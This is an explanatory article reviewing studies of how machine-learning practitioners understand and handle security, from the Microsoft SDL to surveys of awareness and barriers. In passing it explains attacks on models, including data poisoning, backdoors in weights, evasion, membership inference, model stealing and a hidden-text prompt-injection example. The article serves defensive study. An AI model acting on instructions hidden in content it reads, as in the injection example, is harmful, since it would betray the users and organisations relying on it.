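# Does the AI and Machine-Learning Community Have a Cybersecurity Culture? Evidence on How Practitioners Treat Deployment Security

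## What would count as a cybersecurity culture in AI?

Cybersecurity culture is the shared knowledge, attitudes, habits and division of responsibility that determine whether people protect computer systems without being told to. In artificial intelligence (AI), those people are the ones who research, build and run machine-learning systems. In machine learning (ML), the method behind most current AI, a program finds patterns in a large set of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. The result is a model, which a company can use to sort email, read medical scans or answer customers. Deployment means putting that model where real users, outside data or other software can reach it. An ML practitioner is anyone who builds, trains, adapts or runs models as work, whatever their job title.

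An ML system needs the same conventional security as any other software, such as access control, patches, careful handling of passwords and limits on network access. Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or predicts, and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, notes that many AI systems are open to both conventional and AML attacks. It leaves attacks on the platform underneath the model to the ordinary cybersecurity literature.

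### From raw data to a running model

Suppose an insurer wants a model that flags fraudulent claims. It first collects several years of past claims, each labelled honest or fraudulent. A typical conventional security failure at this step is a database that anyone on the internet can read because nobody set a password. The typical adversarial machine learning (AML) attack is poisoning, or tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves. A fraud ring might file hundreds of small, ordinary-looking claims through one repair shop so that the model learns to classify that shop's claims as honest.

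The next stage is training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's predictions match the labels. Engineers often do this on rented machines with open-source libraries, and a thief with one engineer's password can access the machines and their data. An AML attacker who can alter the training code can do subtler things, such as insert a backdoor, a chosen pattern in the input that reliably triggers a chosen answer. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an attack on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The attacker manipulates the randomness to make the model worse at recognising particular classes.

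The team then saves the weights to a file, a step called serialization. Some of the file formats can run code on the computer that loads them. A conventional security failure at this stage is letting every employee and contractor open the folder, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The adversarial machine learning (AML) attack is to edit the weights. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) includes malicious changes to the weights in its map of the pipeline, as another way to introduce a backdoor.

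At deployment, the insurer connects the model to a website. A server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet is an exposed endpoint, even if it requires a login. Leaving out the login is the conventional security failure. Most of the well-known AML attacks also happen at this step, because many of them require only sending the model inputs and reading its answers.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the face checks of the identity service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

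In membership inference, an attacker queries a model to find out whether a given record was in its training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. A simple version of the attack, which Vassilev and colleagues rate among the most efficient, works because training lowers a model's error on its training examples. The attacker computes the model's error on the target record and guesses that the record was in the training data if that error is below the average for training examples.

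Model stealing is copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. A rival insurer could send the model thousands of invented claims, record the verdicts and train its own model on the results. The copy only approximates the original, whereas a thief who downloads the weights from an open folder gets the exact model. The owner suffers a similar loss in both cases, but only the first theft requires expertise in adversarial machine learning (AML).

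In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, will read and act on. If the insurer uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters, one letter might contain an instruction to recommend payment, written in white type on a white page.

The last step is monitoring. A conventional failure here is keeping no usable logs, so nobody notices an intruder. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes ML environments as "illegible to security analysts", who cannot see how the models are running. The AML failure is again poisoning, since many deployed models keep learning from what users send. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day, after users poisoned it through conversation. Around the same time, attackers sent millions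 of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour.

The distinction between conventional security and AML matters when judging a security culture. A database password is easy to set up and works, so a missing one is evidence of how the people who run the database treat security. Vassilev and colleagues report that the most promising defences against evasion reduce accuracy or require heavy computation, and that stronger attacks have broken many of the others. A team without these defences may therefore be careless, or may have considered them and decided that the drawbacks were too great.

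Real systems also mix the two. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed ML systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found often lay in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models still processed that input, a problem that making each model more accurate would not have fixed.

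### Four things an observer can check

Definitions of security culture tend to be broad. *Cyber Security Culture in organisations* (2017), from the European Union's network security agency, ENISA, includes knowledge, beliefs, perceptions, attitudes, assumptions, norms and values, and how these show in behaviour. *Cyber security culture principles* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as the collective understanding of "what is normal and valued in the workplace". Neither can be captured by a single measurement, so ENISA breaks culture into dimensions and chooses a method for each, and it reproduces a commercial toolkit with seven dimensions. For people who build ML systems, four are enough to organise the evidence: what they know, what they say matters, what they do, and how their organisations assign responsibility.

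Knowledge is the easiest to test. An interviewer can ask an engineer to explain an attack or, better, to show where it would enter the engineer's own system. Bieringer and colleagues had 15 practitioners at European start-ups draw their own ML pipelines and discuss the threats to them, which is harder to fake than ticking a box to say they are familiar with an attack.

Evidence of what people say matters comes mostly from questionnaires, which ask respondents to rate their agreement with statements such as "It is my responsibility to protect the information of my organisation" on a five-point scale. Uchendu, Nurse and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a cyber security culture*, reviewed 58 studies of security culture and found that questionnaires and surveys were the most common instrument. They warn that the method has several weaknesses, and ENISA names one of them, that respondents give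 the desirable answer. Few engineers will tell a researcher that security is unimportant, so high scores on this dimension are much weaker evidence than low ones.

Measuring behaviour requires observation rather than questions. ENISA suggests checking log files to see whether staff lock their screens, and sending fake phishing emails to see whether they click on strange links. The equivalents in ML are the code and model files that developers publish, internet scans for exposed endpoints, and records of break-ins. This evidence also has limits. For example, a scan can find a server with no login, but it may not reveal whether the owner is a hospital or a student who forgot to switch off an experiment.

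Responsibility for security can be seen in job descriptions, budgets and release rules, including whether anyone has the authority to hold back an unsafe system. Where possible, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed both the developer who built the models and the person in charge of securing the infrastructure at each organisation. In some organisations the two worked in different teams, and in others one person did both jobs. When the jobs are separate, each person can assume that the other is securing the model. Uchendu and colleagues found that top management support was the most common factor in the literature, appearing in 34 of the 58 studies, while accountability and responsibility appeared in nine.

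Studies of AI security often measure knowledge and infer behaviour from it. An experiment from ordinary programming shows why that is risky. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a working day to write the registration and login code for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half only that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Within each half, some students used a framework with ready-made code for safe password storage, and the rest had to write that code themselves.

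Students given no instruction about security stored the passwords in plain text. Some of them understood security well but did not apply what they knew, while some students with very little security knowledge wrote safe code. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, reports that 70% of students who had the instruction attempted secure storage, compared with 10% of those who did not. The uninstructed students' excuse was that they would have taken more care with a commercial product. But in a field study, freelance developers did not think of security without a prompt either.

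The experiment had only twenty students and did not involve machine learning. Still, it separates what programmers know from what they do more clearly than any survey can, and it suggests that their tools are also a cause of insecure code. The ready-made code protected only those who thought to switch it on. A secure default, a setting that is safe unless the user deliberately changes it, would also have protected those who forgot. Bad practice in ML may likewise come from the tools as much as from the people, and a survey of attitudes would not show that.

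### Who belongs to "the AI community"

The phrase covers at least five groups, who face different attackers and have different powers to stop them.

Academic researchers build models to learn something and publish it. Many of their models never have users, and an open server on a university network may hold nothing worth stealing. Some academics are experts on adversarial machine learning, but Evtimov and colleagues observe that the great majority of research in that field examines a single neural network in isolation from the software around it. Expertise in breaking models therefore doesn't guarantee skill in running a service.

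Company practitioners are the data scientists and ML engineers at banks, hospitals, retailers and software firms. How they build their systems determines what they can protect. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' sample of 28 organisations, 16 used standard ML toolkits, ten rented ML as a service from a cloud provider, and two built their systems from scratch. A customer of a cloud service cannot inspect the training data and depends on the provider for much of the model's security.

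Open-source developers write toolkits and share finished models for others to download. They may never deploy anything themselves, but anyone who installs their work without changing the settings uses the defaults they chose.

Teams that build on language models often don't train models themselves. They connect someone else's model to company documents, a web browser or a command line, and many of them come from web development rather than ML. Prompt injection is a particular problem for them because they give the model access to private data it could leak and tools it could misuse.

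Leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and keep their flagship models' weights on machines they control. Because those weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, a laboratory has to plan for industrial spies and foreign intelligence services that a regional insurer would not face.

A finding about one group is weak evidence about another. A careless default in a popular toolkit is no evidence of how well a laboratory protects its model weights, and a laboratory's large security team does nothing to secure a start-up that calls the laboratory's model over the internet.

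### A yardstick from ordinary software

The conventional software industry had to confront its own security problems in the early 2000s, and Microsoft's part in this is unusually well documented. In July 2001 a computer worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server. Siva Kumar and colleagues trace the worm to an error in one line of code that ran by default. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all staff in a memo that when new features competed with fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the memo and suspected it was a public relations exercise.

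Microsoft then paused development. According to a slide on the website of the computing association USENIX, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times, 7,000 programmers stopped work for February 2002 to take security training. Siva Kumar and colleagues put the pause at two months. This effort led to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Lipner and Howard (2005) describe from inside the company in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*.

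Annual training became compulsory for engineers working on any software the process covered. Lipner and Howard explain that this was because new computer science graduates generally arrived unable to design or test secure software. Even those who had taken a security course were more likely to have studied cryptographic algorithms than the common coding errors behind real break-ins.

Security review moved to the start of a project. A central group assigned each product team a security adviser, known internally as the "security buddy", who stayed with the team until release. During design, the team wrote a threat model, which described who might attack, what they could reach and what they wanted. For each component, the engineers listed the assets, the interfaces that led to them, the possible harms and the countermeasures. The code then went through automated scanning, manual review and tests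 with deliberately malformed inputs. The central group ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of the process, above hiring people to attack the finished product.

Release now depended on a Final Security Review, which people outside the product team conducted two to six months before the software was complete. The reviewers interviewed the developers and rechecked bugs that the team had dismissed as harmless. If they found a pattern of flaws, the team was supposed to go back and fix whatever had caused them. The rules applied to any software that would handle personal data, run inside an organisation or connect to a network, which would include nearly every deployed ML system.

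All this took time, even with the chief backer at the top of the company. Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior leaders authorised the SDL as a formal process only in about 2004. The first products to go through it from inception to release came out in November 2005, almost four years after the memo (Microsoft, 2005).

The results look good, but the numbers come from the company that made the change. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who also worked at Microsoft, cite a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to its successor, Vista, and a 91% fall between two versions of the database product SQL Server. Much else changed between those versions, and Lipner and Howard themselves thought in 2005 that it was too early to make conclusive claims. Other firms were persuaded enough to copy the process, and 122 organisations, including Google, IBM, Facebook and Netflix,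 had adopted it in some form by 2020.

Not all of the SDL carries over to machine learning. Evtimov and colleagues found that even basic measures, such as rejecting invalid inputs and patching flaws, are difficult to apply to modern models. A defender often cannot tell an attack from an unfamiliar input. Microsoft was still adapting the SDL in February 2026, when it described an expansion to cover security concerns specific to AI (Microsoft, 2026). ML teams can adopt the organisational parts without waiting for advances in research, by holding a yearly course, writing a threat model, naming an adviser and letting an outsider review the system before release.

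## What do machine-learning practitioners know about attacks on their systems?

Most of the evidence comes from three studies published between 2020 and 2022. The first is the Microsoft study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, which covered 28 organisations. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners online. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139. All three found that many people who build models professionally knew little about adversarial machine learning (AML). It is harder to say how little, because the samples are small and each team measured knowledge differently.

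### Whom the researchers asked

The 28 organisations in the Microsoft study should have been better prepared than most. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. All of them already knew the SDL from ordinary software, and Siva Kumar and colleagues chose only organisations with fairly mature ML programmes. They do not explain how they found these organisations, but they acknowledge that they spoke to no start-ups and that most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe.

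Boenisch and colleagues ran their survey from July to October 2020. They posted the link on their institutes' websites and social media accounts and in ML groups on Reddit and LinkedIn, and did not pay respondents. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 finished the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the team removed students. Most worked in Europe (64), and most had no more than three years of experience with ML (49). Respondents could name several fields of work, and more named academic research (48) than industry (38). Only 27 listed deployment and maintenance among their daily tasks. The remark in the paper's title is much less alarming in context, because it came from a respondent whose systems were "research oriented rather than production oriented".

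Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents first from their own contacts, then by joining online communities for ML practitioners and messaging members directly, which worked better than public posts. One community had formed around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for attacking and defending models, so its members had probably already encountered adversarial machine learning (AML). About two thirds of the 139 respondents were ML engineers, ML researchers or data scientists. As many as 35 were academics without industry experience, although the questions were about security in industry.

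### How many had heard of the attacks

Only five of the 28 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they had a working knowledge of AML. Boenisch and colleagues asked only whether respondents were familiar with four attacks, each named and briefly explained. The attacks were poisoning; evasion; inversion, in which an attacker queries a model to extract information about its training data; and impersonation, in which an attacker imitates a real person's data record to get access to a system or to target that person. Of the respondents, 24% had heard of none of the four, but each attack was familiar to more than half.

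In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of respondents reported knowledge of ML, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning (AML). But the questionnaire asked in which areas they had taken "a lecture or intense course", so these figures measure coursework rather than knowledge in general. They include anyone who sat through one lecture and forgot it, and they miss anyone who is self-taught, which is a large group in ML security. When Boenisch and colleagues asked how people had learned about the subject, 73.5% said through practice and 67.5% through self-study, but only 30% through university courses.

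The share of practitioners counted as "knowledgeable" was 18%, 76% or 29% because the three teams used different standards. An engineer may recognise a description of poisoning but not know how to prevent it. None of the teams tested what people knew. The drawing exercise by Bieringer and colleagues came closer to doing so, and it showed that many practitioners did not clearly distinguish adversarial machine learning from conventional security.

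Boenisch and colleagues also gave every respondent an awareness score between 0 and 1. In an earlier pilot, they had asked 41 practitioners and 32 students to describe, in their own words, the threats and defences they knew. They took the main survey's four attacks and 14 defences from those answers. For each of these 18 items, respondents could say they were unfamiliar with it, were familiar with it, or had already put a defence in place.

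The team then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a hidden quantity behind answers that tend to go together. If people who recognise poisoning also tend to recognise watermarking, for example, a general awareness of the field could explain both. One such factor accounted for 34% of the variation in the answers. The team kept the 13 items that correlated with it strongly enough and dropped five, including the one about running models on secure servers. They estimated each person's position on the factor, which ranged from −1.55 to 2.21, and rescaled it. For a person at position x, the calculation is:

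awareness score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) = (x + 1.55) / 3.76

The median score was 0.39, and Boenisch and colleagues describe awareness as relatively low. The median alone doesn't establish this, because the least aware respondent always gets 0 and the most aware always gets 1, however much they know. Boenisch and colleagues also note that both ends of the scale are relative. If exam marks ran from 70 to 100, the same formula would turn an 80 into 0.33 and a 70 into 0. Factor positions also normally average zero, so the mean score in this survey had to be near 1.55 / 3.76, or 0.41. A survey of AML professors could produce the same mean.

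The score is still useful for comparing respondents. Evidence that awareness is low in absolute terms has to come from the raw answers, such as the 24% who recognised none of the attacks. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 83 would give that figure a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points.

The choice of items also affects the score. Familiarity with privacy-preserving record linkage, a specialised way of matching records across databases without revealing sensitive details, was almost as closely related to the underlying factor as familiarity with poisoning was. Someone who understands the main attacks could therefore still score low because they know little about privacy technology.

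### Importance, experience and training

Of the 83 respondents, 54 (65%) called the security of their ML models important or very important, but they knew hardly more about it than the others. The correlation between rated importance and the awareness score was r = .073, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few respondents, the true correlation could be as high as about .28, which would still be weak. Boenisch and colleagues suspect that the 65% is inflated because the questionnaire's introduction said the survey was about protecting ML systems.

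All 28 organisations in the Microsoft study said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning. All six were large organisations or government bodies.

Years of work with ML correlated with the awareness score at r = .36, the strongest relationship that Boenisch and colleagues found, although it accounts for only about an eighth of the variation between people. A single survey cannot show that people learn about attacks as their careers go on, because the more experienced respondents may always have been more curious about security than the newcomers. Respondents who designed their own models or wrote ML tools also scored higher than those who did neither. The level of academic degree made no detectable difference, but 80 of the 83 respondents held at least a bachelor's degree, so the survey provides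 little evidence about education.

Respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey who had taken a course in AML rated every real attack as more relevant to their work than other respondents did. The team calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since a course may make people worry and worried people may sign up for courses. Technical and non-technical staff were about equally concerned, whereas in Boenisch and colleagues' survey people closer to the technology stood out. But the two surveys measured different things, and a product manager can worry about an attack without knowing how it works.

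### Fears and incidents

Siva Kumar and colleagues showed each organisation a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect it most. Poisoning came first with ten choices, followed by model stealing with six. Model inversion and backdoors had four each, membership inference had three and evasion had two. These add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, but a single miscounted answer would not change the order of the top two. The team thinks that Tay, Microsoft's poisoned chatbot, may explain why poisoning came first, and a financial technology company mentioned Tay by name. No organisation chose attacks on physical objects, such as stickers on road signs, and the team suggests that this was because none of them made cars or drones.

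These organisations still worried more about conventional threats than about attacks on their machine-learning systems. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main dangers and said that adversarial machine learning (AML) "looks futuristic".

Before mentioning any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for the most pressing security challenges in their AI work, then sorted the free-text answers into categories. Data came up most, with 52 mentions, often in phrases as vague as "data security". Conventional security had 35 mentions and adversarial machine learning had 21, including seven of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model stealing. The question was about priorities, so the low numbers don't prove ignorance. But they suggest that the familiarity people report after a questionnaire explains an attack is a poor guide to what they think of at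 work.

The team next described five real attacks without naming them and asked how relevant each one was. To check whether respondents were reading carefully, they added a nonsensical sixth, in which altered training data deletes a model that has not been trained yet. Some people rated it highly relevant, but on average it scored far below the real attacks. Poisoning scored highest, in line with the Microsoft interviews. But the questions always came in the same order, with poisoning first, and the team thinks respondents may have tired as they went on.

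Respondents then explained their ratings. The table gives common reasons for four of the attacks, with the number of times each came up.

| Attack | Reasons to consider it relevant | Reasons to consider it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Fits our application (10); would harm the model's performance (9) | Outsiders cannot reach our data (14); does not fit our use of ML (9); doubtful that anyone would try (8) |
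| Evasion | Would harm the model's performance (11); would lead to wrong decisions (4) | Attackers cannot reach the inputs (11); does not fit our use of ML (10); doubtful that anyone would try (7) |
| Membership inference | Would be a data breach (21); would break privacy rules (3) | Does not fit our use of ML (10); our data is not sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | Would cost us intellectual property (8); would help a competitor (5) | Does not fit our use of ML (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7); the model is soon out of date (3) |

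Many of the reasons for dismissing an attack belong in a threat model. One respondent's organisation trained its models on clinical studies that it ran itself, so an outsider would have had little chance to tamper with the data. Other answers showed misunderstandings that a relevance rating alone would not have revealed. Five people dismissed evasion because their training data was of high quality, although evasion does not alter the training data. Six others thought evasion was relevant but did not regard it as a security matter, and one of them attributed it to overfitting, an ordinary fault in which a model learns its training examples too closely.

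Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that somebody or something had already got around one of their AI systems. When Grosse and colleagues asked them to describe the most serious case, nine left the answer blank or were too vague to classify. Six described data breaches, and four described conventional attacks, including two in which intruders hijacked computing power.

Only five of the reported incidents involved adversarial machine learning, and some of those were doubtful. Two respondents described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but did not think anyone had caused them on purpose. A third described people who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances of getting a job. The other two were poisoning cases. One was a vague report of retrained systems that gave false outputs. In the other, employees of a partner firm who labeled training data felt threatened by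 automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

The true number of incidents is hard to estimate. Sabotage by resentful staff is very different from the mathematical attacks in most AML papers, and a security team might have treated it as a personnel problem. Respondents described only their worst case, and eight of the 24 had seen more than four, so some AML attacks may have gone unmentioned. Practitioners also can't report attacks they didn't notice.

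### Defences in place

The best-known finding of the Microsoft study is that 22 out of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. The 25 exclude three government organisations that did not give a satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, perhaps because the team added those three to both numbers. The results table also lists the 22 under a different question, whether the organisation secures its ML systems today. The answers could differ, since an organisation without AML tools could still restrict who can use its models.

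Some of the security staff relied on protection that did not exist. Many expected popular ML toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against AML already, because large companies had released them. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that TensorFlow was the only toolkit with consolidated guidance on conventional attacks and links to tools for testing models against AML. One organisation that rented its ML from a cloud provider said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Boenisch and colleagues got a similar answer when they asked how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had changed people's work. One respondent answered only "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service.

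Boenisch and colleagues report that between 10% and 20% of respondents had implemented each of the four attacks in their survey, but the questionnaire asked whether respondents had implemented a defence. Conventional security measures, such as access control, and standard ML measures, such as removing suspicious training data, were much more common, and up to half of respondents had used some of them. Many had heard of methods designed specifically to protect models, but few had used them. Most did not know the privacy methods at all.

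Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven general measures each organisation had. These included documentation, guidelines, security testing and an incident response plan, so a high count shows that a team is organised, not that it can stop evasion. The predictors of a higher count were having seen AI systems circumvented, expecting an attack in the next year, and having a more advanced AI programme. The most advanced programmes had had models in use for more than five years. Company size did not predict the count, and Boenisch and colleagues found no clear link between company size and awareness either.

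The obvious explanation is that organisations take security seriously after something goes wrong, but it may also be that teams that test their systems and handle incidents properly detect more attacks. Respondents who had taken an AML course reported an average of 3.45 measures, compared with 2.72 for the rest. The strength of the evidence for that difference is unclear because Grosse and colleagues report two probabilities of a gap at least this large arising by chance: 0.0024 in the main text and 0.05, the conventional limit for significance, in the appendix.

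These results don't explain why someone who knows about an attack and considers it serious might still do nothing. Mink and colleagues (2023) later asked 21 data scientists and engineers about this.

### Who did not answer

People who find a subject interesting are more likely to complete a long, unpaid questionnaire about it. Only 6% of those who clicked on Boenisch and colleagues' link reached the end, and the team acknowledged that their sample might therefore know and care more about security than most practitioners. Grosse and colleagues have more direct evidence of this bias, since nine people looked at their questionnaire and declined to take part because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic or did not think it relevant to their field. Their answers would almost certainly have lowered the averages.

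Awareness among practitioners at the time was therefore probably lower than either survey suggests. The Microsoft study also tends to overstate awareness, because it concentrated on mature ML programmes and security-sensitive fields. However, organisations worried about their defences may have been keener to talk to Microsoft, which would exaggerate the number without tools.

The 17.3% figure for incidents could be biased in either direction. People with an attack to report have an extra reason to respond, which would raise it. The academics in the sample lower it, since many of them had no deployed system to attack.

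All three studies also missed whole groups. Boenisch and colleagues' sample included only five respondents from Asia, and Grosse and colleagues could reach only people who read English. Neither survey was likely to attract software developers who add a rented model to a product and don't think of themselves as ML practitioners. That group has since grown. *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than three million custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform alone.

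### Studies since the arrival of language models

All three studies took place before language models became everyday products, and none covered prompt injection. No comparable survey of ML practitioners seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still relies on five-year-old data from Boenisch and colleagues to argue that practitioners know little about ML security.

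The newer studies are smaller or cover a different topic. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe about privacy for *We are not Future-ready* (2025). The developers disagreed about which privacy risks were worst. They knew of ways to reduce those risks but said hardly anyone used them, which resembles the gap between awareness and practice in the older surveys.

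*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) improves on the earlier designs in one respect, because respondents were not told that its survey was about security. The survey asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models how comfortable they would be running short scripts that load a shared model. When a script switched off the toolkit's safety setting, 44 (83%) ticked the risk that the file could run its own code as a reason for discomfort. Most of this group evidently recognised a conventional danger in code when given a list of possible concerns. However, nine of the 53 were cybersecurity specialists, and the survey did not test whether people knew about poisoning or evasion.

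Zhang and colleagues come closest to covering the developers whom the older surveys missed. They interviewed 28 people in China who work alone or in small teams outside companies to build AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through other software. Only one had a background in security or privacy. When asked about security and privacy risks, the developers tended to talk about harmful content and false answers. They showed little awareness of evasion or of what outside services might do with their users' data.

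Zhang and colleagues recruited most of the developers through the social network Rednote, and interviews with 28 people cannot show how common these views are. But some practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey also confused a failing model with a model under attack. The developers in Zhang and colleagues' study learned about risk mainly from personal experience and users' complaints. Complaints about rude or false answers may not alert developers to data theft, because users may never find out that someone has stolen their data.

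## Why do teams leave machine-learning systems undefended?

Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked 21 practitioners what stops them from defending their models. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, paid $89 for a 90-minute interview and did not mention security or privacy in the advertisement, so they were less likely than the earlier survey teams to attract people who already cared about the subject. The interviewers also left security out of their opening questions to see whether participants would raise it themselves. They asked about adversarial machine learning (AML) later and gave everyone the same definition.

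The 21 participants had between one and 14 years of experience, and their work ranged from valuing property to transcribing conference calls. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning (AML). Some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic images and other data. Twenty had not implemented a defence, and none monitored their models for attacks.

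Mink and colleagues sorted the barriers into three groups: exposure to the subject, assessment of the risk and implementation of a defence. They set out to identify barriers, not to measure how common they are, and they warn that people on Upwork may not represent practitioners in general. Most participants had never tried to install a defence, so their views on how hard it would be are largely predictions.

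### Nobody asks for it

Machine learning produces more new methods than anyone can follow, so participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which almost never included adversarial machine learning (AML). Many project requirements came from clients and managers, who participants thought were unlikely to know about attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords, phishing and access to code and data.

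A few participants had taken more specialised courses, such as the one for the commercial CompTIA Security+ certificate, often because a client or government agency expected it. One engineer had collected certificates to convince big clients that the firm took data privacy seriously. Practitioners evidently study security when a contract depends on it. But in 2023 Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning, so clients had none to request.

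Only three participants had studied adversarial machine learning at university, and none of them could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had come across the subject by chance in podcasts or on Reddit, where they heard more about attacks than defences. Research papers had the details, but participants found them slow to read and hard to turn into working software. Practitioners usually get help with such papers from colleagues, but in this case their colleagues knew no more than they did. One data engineer's company held lunchtime talks on many subjects outside people's own projects, but the engineer said none had been about security.

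Several participants assumed that security had nothing to do with models. A data scientist who worked on financial forecasts worried that data might leak but saw no danger specific to the model. Membership inference is one such danger, because an attacker without access to the database can still use the model to infer whether a record was in the training data.

The clearest exception was P07, a data scientist who worked with classified military data for a defence intelligence agency. P07 was the only participant who remembered AML being an explicit part of an assigned task, and the only one with colleagues who called themselves experts in the security of machine learning. P07's team saw attacks "all the time", but P07 said AML "sounds like a boogeyman" to many engineers elsewhere. P07 was probably also the one participant who had a defence in place, although Mink and colleagues do not say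 so.

Even P07's clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it. The team also had to persuade private data suppliers that the attacks were real, and some suppliers replied that they had once read a paper about them.

Working for the military does not guarantee this attitude. Another participant, a data engineer whose projects included radar for a defence contractor, considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". An intern who classified aerial images using government data said that colleagues had not been exposed to AML either. Unlike both, P07 had specialists nearby and regular experience of attackers, but one case is not enough to tell which of these advantages mattered more.

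### Tests that miss attacks

All the participants' teams tested their models automatically, because nobody can train a model without measuring its errors. But the usual metrics, such as accuracy, measure how a model performs on ordinary data. Suppose a fraud model judges 99% of test claims correctly. That is a good result for the insurer, but an attacker needs the model to accept only one fraudulent claim, and can keep changing the details until it does.

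Some teams tried to break their models by hand. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that made the model fail. Other teams entered negative numbers, very large numbers and unusual formats. These tests find ordinary bugs but are unlikely to find the inputs an attack algorithm produces by calculating which small changes would most alter the model's output. Only one participant had deliberately tested a model for adversarial machine-learning weaknesses before anything went wrong.

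Monitoring had the same limitation. Some participants tracked accuracy after release or compared current data with last month's, while others waited for clients to report errors. These methods might reveal a crude poisoning attack, but probably not a single successful evasion. Teams that cannot detect attacks have no incidents to show a manager who asks whether a defence is worth the money.

Several participants who knew about adversarial machine learning had the wrong threat model. One engineer worked for a contractor whose models anyone could query through a public interface, but believed that evasion required deep access to the company's own servers. Researchers have built evasion attacks against models that they could only query, so the public interface was enough.

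A data scientist and manager in banking made a similar mistake. Clients could send data to the bank's models and receive predictions, and the manager expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. Both participants assumed an attacker would have to break in, and overlooked customers who already had legitimate access. A dishonest client could use ordinary queries to extract information about the training data.

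*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* describes the same false confidence among ordinary programmers, who stored passwords insecurely while believing they followed best practice. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, new misconceptions appeared just after the interviewers had defined AML and given examples, and correcting them took a detailed discussion. A short warning about AML may therefore leave people with the wrong idea of what to protect.

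### Confusing an attack with a break-in

Bieringer and colleagues had found much the same confusion in their 15 interviews with practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They also approached two multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments. Participants first drew their pipelines and the threats they could think of. The researchers then described specific attacks and asked how these would work against the participants' projects. They date the interviews to 2019 but report holding them online because of COVID-19, so the year is probably a mistake.

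When participants discussed adversarial machine learning, they often began talking about conventional security instead. One healthcare practitioner started reasoning about evasion and ended up asking who would know the company's keys. A colleague at the same company thought membership inference would require someone to log in to their computers. A practitioner in retail believed an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although poisoned data can arrive through an ordinary upload. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module, which is reasonable because the word has long had that meaning in ordinary software. Bieringer and colleagues accept that their terminology caused this misunderstanding.

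The team also checked whether participants were using two sets of words for the same threats. They labelled each transcript passage by topic and counted how often labels occurred together. Code theft appeared with model stealing six times and without it only once. But membership inference and data breaches appeared together only twice, although 11 participants mentioned data breaches. Participants blurred the boundary between AML and conventional security but did not treat them as one subject.

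They also took AML attacks less seriously than conventional ones, which they saw as a fact of life. Seven of the 15 doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to carry out an AML attack. The representative of one company that let users upload images was not worried about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it yet.

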